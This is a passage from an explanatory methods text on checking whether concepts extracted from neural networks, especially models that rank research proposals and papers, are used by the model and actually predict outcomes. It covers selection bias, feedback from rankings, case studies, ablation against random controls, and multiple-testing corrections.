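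Waiting longer also has a drawback, because the field's methods and interests may have changed by the time a ten-year record is complete, and the record may no longer apply to new proposals.

Proposals that nobody funds produce no results, yet a funder has to rank them alongside the rest. A citation model learns from completed papers, and a benchmark model learns from methods that researchers have run and usually published. If a funder received 200 proposals and funded 80, the other 120 would have no results unless someone else funded them.

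| | Proposals | Funded | Successes among the funded | Possible success rate if all had been funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to release a tool | 100 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 24% to 84% |
| No such plan | 100 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 16% to 76% |

Each range in the last column runs from the result if every unfunded proposal would have failed to the result if every one would have succeeded. The ranges overlap almost completely, so without further assumptions the record can't show whether tool proposals are better in general.

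Tool proposals might even be worse on average, the reverse of what the record suggests. If the funder was skeptical of tools and backed only the most convincing tool proposals, those 40 would still do well. Adding more funded projects from the same process would make the 60% and 40% more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

A funder can correct for this by funding a random tenth of the proposals it would normally reject and counting each result as ten rejected proposals in the analysis. The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues tested are also useful because researchers carried them out whether or not they promised a publishable result. Accuracy on these ideas was 63.6%, lower than the 77% on the full set of published pairs but close to the 64.4% on the harder published pairs about language processing. The sample of unpublished ideas is too small to tell whether testing on published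 work overstates these models' accuracy.

### Rankings that bring about their own success

Once a funder acts on a ranking, the ranking can change the outcomes that people later use to check it. In this invented example, a model scores proposals by fashionable vocabulary, and the funder mostly follows its scores. Half of the funded projects succeed and a tenth of the unfunded ones do, regardless of wording.

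| | Funded | Successes with funding | Unfunded | Successes without funding | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-ranked proposals | 80 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 42 |
| 100 low-ranked proposals | 20 | 10 | 80 | 8 | 18 |

High-ranked proposals succeed more than twice as often as low-ranked ones, but only because of funding. An outcome check on the whole group would therefore make fashionable vocabulary look like a sign of research value. Comparing only the funded projects exposes the problem, because half succeed whether they ranked high or low. That comparison would not expose it if a high rank also brought better students, more publicity or more patience from the funder.

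Citations can feed back on themselves even when no funder is involved. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave language models real papers, hid details such as prestige, and limited how many they could cite. Models from different companies preferred the same papers, and this preference could be predicted from the title and abstract alone. The paper did not detect it in experts who chose from the same lists. Combining several models removed less than half of the excess concentration on favored papers. The paper cautions that its benchmark, which covers only one topic, can't establish how models affect a whole literature.

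If researchers let language models choose more of their references, citation counts will increasingly reflect whatever preference those models share. Scientific Judge is also a language model, so it may already share some of that preference. Its accuracy in predicting citations could then rise without any improvement in its judgment of research, and a concept behind the preference would appear better confirmed each year.

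To guard against this, researchers can record a model's rankings and keep them from funders, reviewers and authors until the outcomes are known. If a funder wants to use the rankings immediately, it can award part of its budget by a lottery that doesn't use them. A high rank then doesn't affect which projects in the lottery get money, and if nobody involved knows the ranks, it can't attract extra help either.

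## Studies that apply both checks to one concept

Outside research evaluation, a few teams have extracted a concept from a neural network and then tested it on real-world data. None of them ablated the concept, so their evidence that the network uses it is less direct than evidence from a full use check.

### Faces and judges' decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the judge should base this decision on the defendant's risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict these decisions from mug shots in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and tested it on 9,604 other cases. Judges jailed 23.3% of those defendants. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher among the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions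 than among the quarter with the lowest.

To find out which features of a face affected the predictions, they used a second network that generates realistic mug shots. They changed a generated face step by step to raise its predicted chance of detention, in one case from 13% to 41%. Then 54 online participants compared pairs of these images, guessed which defendant was more likely to go to jail, and described the difference. Nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. When the researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held roughly constant, about 22% of a new group mentioned how wide or full the face was, a feature the paper calls "heavy-faced".

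Other raters scored the real mug shots for both features. The table shows how much detention changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | Network's predicted detention rate | Judges' actual detention rate | Judges' actual rate, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −1.7 points | −2.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Heavy-faced | −2.2 points | −2.8 points | −2.6 points |

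The controls include demographics, facial features from earlier psychology research, other people's guesses about who would go to jail, and the other new feature. With all these controls included, the result for grooming narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the result for heavy faces remains strong.

The first column and the altered faces are good evidence that the network responds to these features or to something close to them. But the second network may change several features at once if they often occur together in real photographs. Participants might then name a feature that merely accompanies the one the network uses. A more direct use check would vary grooming alone and record the network's prediction.

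The other two columns establish the predictive claim about judges, although the two features together account for only 0.6% of the variation in their decisions. To test the causal claim, Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment in which online participants played the judge and saw faces with randomly altered grooming or fullness. Participants were more likely to detain people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This is evidence that the features affect ordinary people's decisions, but the researchers say that only a field experiment could settle the question for judges.

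### True of judges, but of defendants?

Judges might rely on faces because they reveal something about risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this with records of who was arrested again. The detention rate was 0.61 points higher for each one-point increase in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest, and 0.70 points higher for each one-point increase in the network's face-based prediction. If judges used faces only as a sign of risk, the rearrest rate would have to be 0.70/0.61 = 1.14 points higher for each one-point increase in the face-based prediction. Among released defendants, it was 0.61 points higher.

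So the face-based prediction is related to rearrest, but too weakly to explain how much judges rely on it. The records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, just as a funder can't see what rejected proposals would have produced. For the overall figure to reach 1.14, the relationship between the prediction and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among released ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan find this implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. Their calculation assumes that judges respond equally to a point of risk whether they infer it from a face or a criminal record. It also uses the whole face-based prediction, so it doesn't show whether grooming or a heavy face predicts rearrest.

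A research-value model trained on a funding panel's decisions would raise the same problem. If it relied on polished writing, and polished proposals won more grants in later rounds, the outcome check would show only that polish predicts panels' decisions. Someone would have to follow the projects to find out whether polished proposals lead to better research. Citations also record people's decisions, in this case about what to cite.

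### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

Movva and colleagues (2025) developed a method that searches text for concepts without starting from a model's predictions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. First, a sparse autoencoder converts each document's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, into separate features. Next, a statistical model picks the features that best predict an outcome. Finally, a language model compares documents that strongly activate a feature with documents that don't activate it, and describes the difference.

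Researchers can test the resulting hypothesis on held-out text by labeling new documents according to the description and checking whether the label predicts the outcome. They label the documents without using the feature because the description of it can be wrong. For example, a feature described as "announces a software library" might also respond to DNA libraries in biology papers, and those papers might be the only reason it predicts the outcome.

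A test like this can establish the predictive claim but not whether a model uses the concept, because the researchers built the statistical model to find predictive features, not to explain an existing model. *Position* (2025) similarly distinguishes looking for concepts that predict a target variable from looking for concepts that are active while a language model performs a task.

For research papers, the second step could easily select features that reflect topic or reputation. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* notes that this step works with any statistical model, so researchers can condition the selection on other variables. They could then look for features that predict citations after controlling for topic and reputation.

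### A possible marker of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* comes closer to combining the two checks. It studies Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on DNA and methylation, a chemical change to DNA that affects how genes work. Prima Mente used the model's activations to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

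Probes could predict both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, Goodfire split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and applied gradient attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. Attribution is better evidence than a probe that a model uses a concept, but it can misestimate the effect of large changes, and Goodfire reports no ablation to confirm the result.

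The researchers then measured fragment length directly and trained a simple classifier on those measurements, without using Pleiades. They tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measurements in the classifier | Score on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
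|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, which is some evidence for the predictive claim. The evidence that fragment length predicts better than methylation is weaker, because the two intervals overlap widely. The separate group differed in age and method of diagnosis, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of the first study, but a confounder present in both studies could still explain it. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability shows which features drive a model's predictions but can't distinguish disease biology from artifacts of data collection.

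The design would suit a research-value model because the final test doesn't depend on the model. Once researchers can define reusability well enough to measure it in papers, they can test it against those papers' outcomes even if the concept vector was inaccurate.

### Models that rank papers

Nobody seems to have published a study that ablates or steers a concept in a model that ranks papers or research ideas. The closest study is *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, which had Google's Gemma 2 language models summarize 38,639 computer science papers. It then trained a decision tree on the models' internal features to separate the most-cited quarter of papers from the least-cited. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 72% across three combinations of model and autoencoder, compared with 65% for a standard text classifier.

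The tree uses these features by construction, but Gemma wasn't ranking the papers, so the study can't show which features Gemma would use to rank them. To interpret and name the features, the researchers consulted a service that shows how a model's writing changes when someone fixes a feature at a chosen level. This is a kind of steering, but they did not test its effect on a ranking.

They also tested journal prestige as an outcome, using a standard score. Features for surveys and reviews were among the main predictors of citations in all three setups, but not of prestige. That fits the idea that surveys attract citations for reasons specific to surveys. The comparison is limited because the prestige score is also based on citations.

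*RankSteer* (2026) tests whether steering a language model improves its ranking of search results. One vector improved the ranking but made the model less accurate at judging whether a document was relevant. A second vector improved the ranking by less and left that accuracy unchanged. Relevance to a search query is much easier to judge than the value of research.

### A complete test of reusability

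All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers extract a reusability vector from a research-value model that scores abstracts one at a time. They fix the vector, record their predictions, and test it on 2,000 new pairs of papers. The papers in each pair share a field and a publication date, and citation records show which one did better. The model gives that paper the higher score in 1,600 pairs. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, raters who don't know the model's scores agree that one paper is clearly more reusable.

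The researchers ablate the concept's vector and compare the result with 199 random controls. For each control, they remove random directions until this flips as many pairs as ablating the vector did.

| Result of the ablation | Reusability vector | Random directions (average) |
|---|---|---|
| The more reusable paper falls behind | 110 | 32 |
| The more reusable paper moves ahead | 10 | 16 |
| A pair with no clear difference in reusability flips | 40 | 112 |
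| All flips | 160 | 160 |
| Mistakes corrected | 50 | 70 |
| Right answers spoiled | 110 | 90 |
| Right answers afterward | 1,540 | 1,580 |

The first two rows show the use check. The net number of falls is 100 for reusability, compared with 16 for the average control and no more than 41 for any of the 199 controls. If reusability were no different from the controls, it would have the highest number by chance 1 time in 200.

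Real concepts don't always pass such a check. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) steered nine concepts in a language model and compared each with a random control. Religion and money had strong effects, and law had a weak one that disappeared on a held-out list of words. The other six, including medicine and food, had no reliable effect. The study also measured whether promoting one concept raised the words for the others. For research rankings, ablating vectors for related concepts would similarly test whether an effect is specific to one concept.

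The last three rows of the table show the accuracy check. The model gets 60 fewer answers right when reusability is ablated, compared with 20 fewer for the average control. The difference of 40 is more than three times its standard error of about 12, so reusability helps the model predict citations.

The next step tests whether reusability itself goes with more citations, without using the model's rankings. In the 600 pairs that differ in reusability, the more reusable paper got more citations 368 times, or 61%. Some of those papers also had a more popular topic or better-known authors. The researchers measure both as of the publication date.

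| Paper with the advantage in topic or reputation | Pairs | More reusable paper cited more |
|---|---|---|
| The more reusable one | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| Neither | 200 | 114 (57%) |
| The less reusable one | 100 | 44 (44%) |

Where neither paper has the advantage, the rate is 57%. The average of the other two rates, which roughly cancels the advantage, is also 57%. Combining these gives 57% with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so reusability still predicts citations, though less well than the raw 61% suggests. The researchers shouldn't also control for software downloads, because downloads are one way that reusability could lead to citations, and holding them constant would hide part of a real effect.

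For a second outcome, the researchers measure how often later work depends on a paper. They draw new pairs of papers with similar topics and reputations, and specialists read ten randomly chosen papers that cite each one. The specialists count how many contain a result that depended on the cited paper, which excludes courtesy citations. A popular topic brings more citing papers but doesn't directly raise this count, because the specialists always read ten. Replication would be a worse outcome to use, because releasing software makes a team's work easier to repeat regardless of its value. Among 240 pairs with different counts, the more reusable paper has the higher count in 144, or 60%, which is about three standard errors above chance.

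Finally, a funder runs a small randomized trial with 120 accepted grants. It chooses 60 at random and gives each a software engineer. The other 60 each get the amount an engineer would cost, to spend as they like, so extra money can't explain a difference in results. Assessors, who don't know which projects were given an engineer, judge 33 of the first group successful (55%) and 24 of the second (40%).

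The difference is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 33 points, so the trial can't rule out that the engineers made no difference. A trial likely to detect a 15-point effect would need about 340 projects. Even a clear result would only measure the effect of hiring engineers, who may also help by finding errors in the analysis. The funder should check whether the first group released more reusable tools and whether the projects that released them were the ones that improved.

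With these results, the funder has good reason to use reusability when choosing projects, but not yet to require it.

### What other patterns of results would mean

In the table below, "predicts" means that work with more of the concept does better after controlling for topic and reputation. A "no" means that a test large enough to find a useful effect didn't find one.

| Used by the model | Accuracy after ablation | Predicts citations | Predicts the second outcome | Randomized trial | Conclusion |
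|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Falls | Yes | Yes | Helps | Select projects for the concept and encourage it. |
| Yes | Falls | Yes | Yes | No effect | Select for the concept, but don't ask projects to adopt it. |
| Yes | Falls | Yes | No | Not yet worth running | The concept may attract citations without improving research. |
| Yes | Falls | No | No | Not yet worth running | The concept probably stands in for topic or reputation. |
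| Yes | Rises | Yes | Yes | Worth running | The concept is true, but the model weighs it badly. |
| Yes | Rises | No | No | Not worth running | The concept misleads the model. |
| No | Unchanged | Yes | Yes | Worth running | Consider the concept alongside the model's score. |
| No | Unchanged | No | Yes | Worth running | Citations may miss the concept's value, as with large samples. |
| No | Unchanged | No | No | Not worth running | Drop the concept. |

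When ablation raises accuracy, researchers can investigate by changing the concept's weight gradually. They replace the activations $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - (1-w)\,\frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v,$$

where $w = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, $w = 0$ is ordinary ablation, and a negative $w$ reverses the concept. The invented figures below are right answers out of 2,000 for three different concepts.

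| Concept | $w = 1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0$ | $w = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to citations | 1,600 | 1,630 | 1,640 | 1,630 |
| Predicts more citations, but has too much weight | 1,600 | 1,635 | 1,620 | 1,555 |
| Predicts more citations, but counts against a paper | 1,600 | 1,640 | 1,664 | 1,672 |

Ablation improves the model in all three cases, but only the first concept should be removed. The second should keep about half of its weight, and the third should count in a paper's favor. A researcher who tested only full ablation would wrongly discard two concepts that track citations. Accuracy might also improve at a lower weight because the concept had been adding to another error in the model, so the researcher should compare the result with the concept's own success rate. The researcher should choose the weight on one set of pairs and measure the gain on another, because the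 best of several settings will look better than it is on the pairs used to choose it.

### Screening thousands of concepts

The worked example tested one concept that the researchers had chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder can supply thousands of concepts, and the ones in *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* had about 16,000 features each. Suppose that 100 of 16,000 concepts predict citations and that a test detects 80% of those. With the usual 5% threshold, the test would flag 80 concepts that predict citations and about 795 of the 15,900 that don't, so about 91% of the apparent discoveries would be false.

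Reusability would look much less convincing if it had come from such a search. Its success rate of 57% was 3.2 standard errors above chance. A useless concept would land at least that far from chance, in either direction, about 0.14% of the time, so about 22 of 16,000 useless concepts would do so.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 600 pairs per concept, a success rate would then have to reach about 59.5%. This makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it would also reject many real concepts. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

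$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

The researchers keep the first $k$ concepts. Under standard assumptions about how the tests are related, on average at most 5% of the concepts they keep will be false discoveries. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly recommends combining a large search for hypotheses with methods designed for testing many hypotheses.

These corrections don't fix exaggerated estimates. A concept is more likely to pass a strict threshold if luck has raised its score, so the concepts that pass tend to do worse on new data. Researchers should therefore screen on one set of papers and test the shortlist on another. Resampling the first set doesn't replace the second. Goodfire had 2,478 candidate measurements and kept the 11 that its selection method picked in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the 81 people in the training group. A pattern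 that separates those people by luck will also appear in many of the resamples. The separate group of 25 people was a much better safeguard, but Goodfire tried six classifiers on it, so the highest score is probably a little too high.

Ludwig and Mullainathan largely avoided this problem. Participants described what they saw in the altered faces, and the researchers then tested only two features against thousands of real decisions.

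Use checks also need a correction for multiple comparisons. If the model used none of 16,000 concepts, about 80 would still beat all 199 random controls by chance. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold through random controls alone would take about 320,000 controls. Making a shortlist with gradient attribution or an outcome check, then ablating only the concepts on it, takes much less computation.

Researchers can also create a multiple-testing problem with a single concept. If they try five layers, four steering strengths and three periods for counting citations, they have 60 versions of the test. At a 5% significance threshold, about three would pass by chance even if the concept had no effect. Researchers should make these choices before looking at the test data, or report all 60 results and correct for the number of tests.
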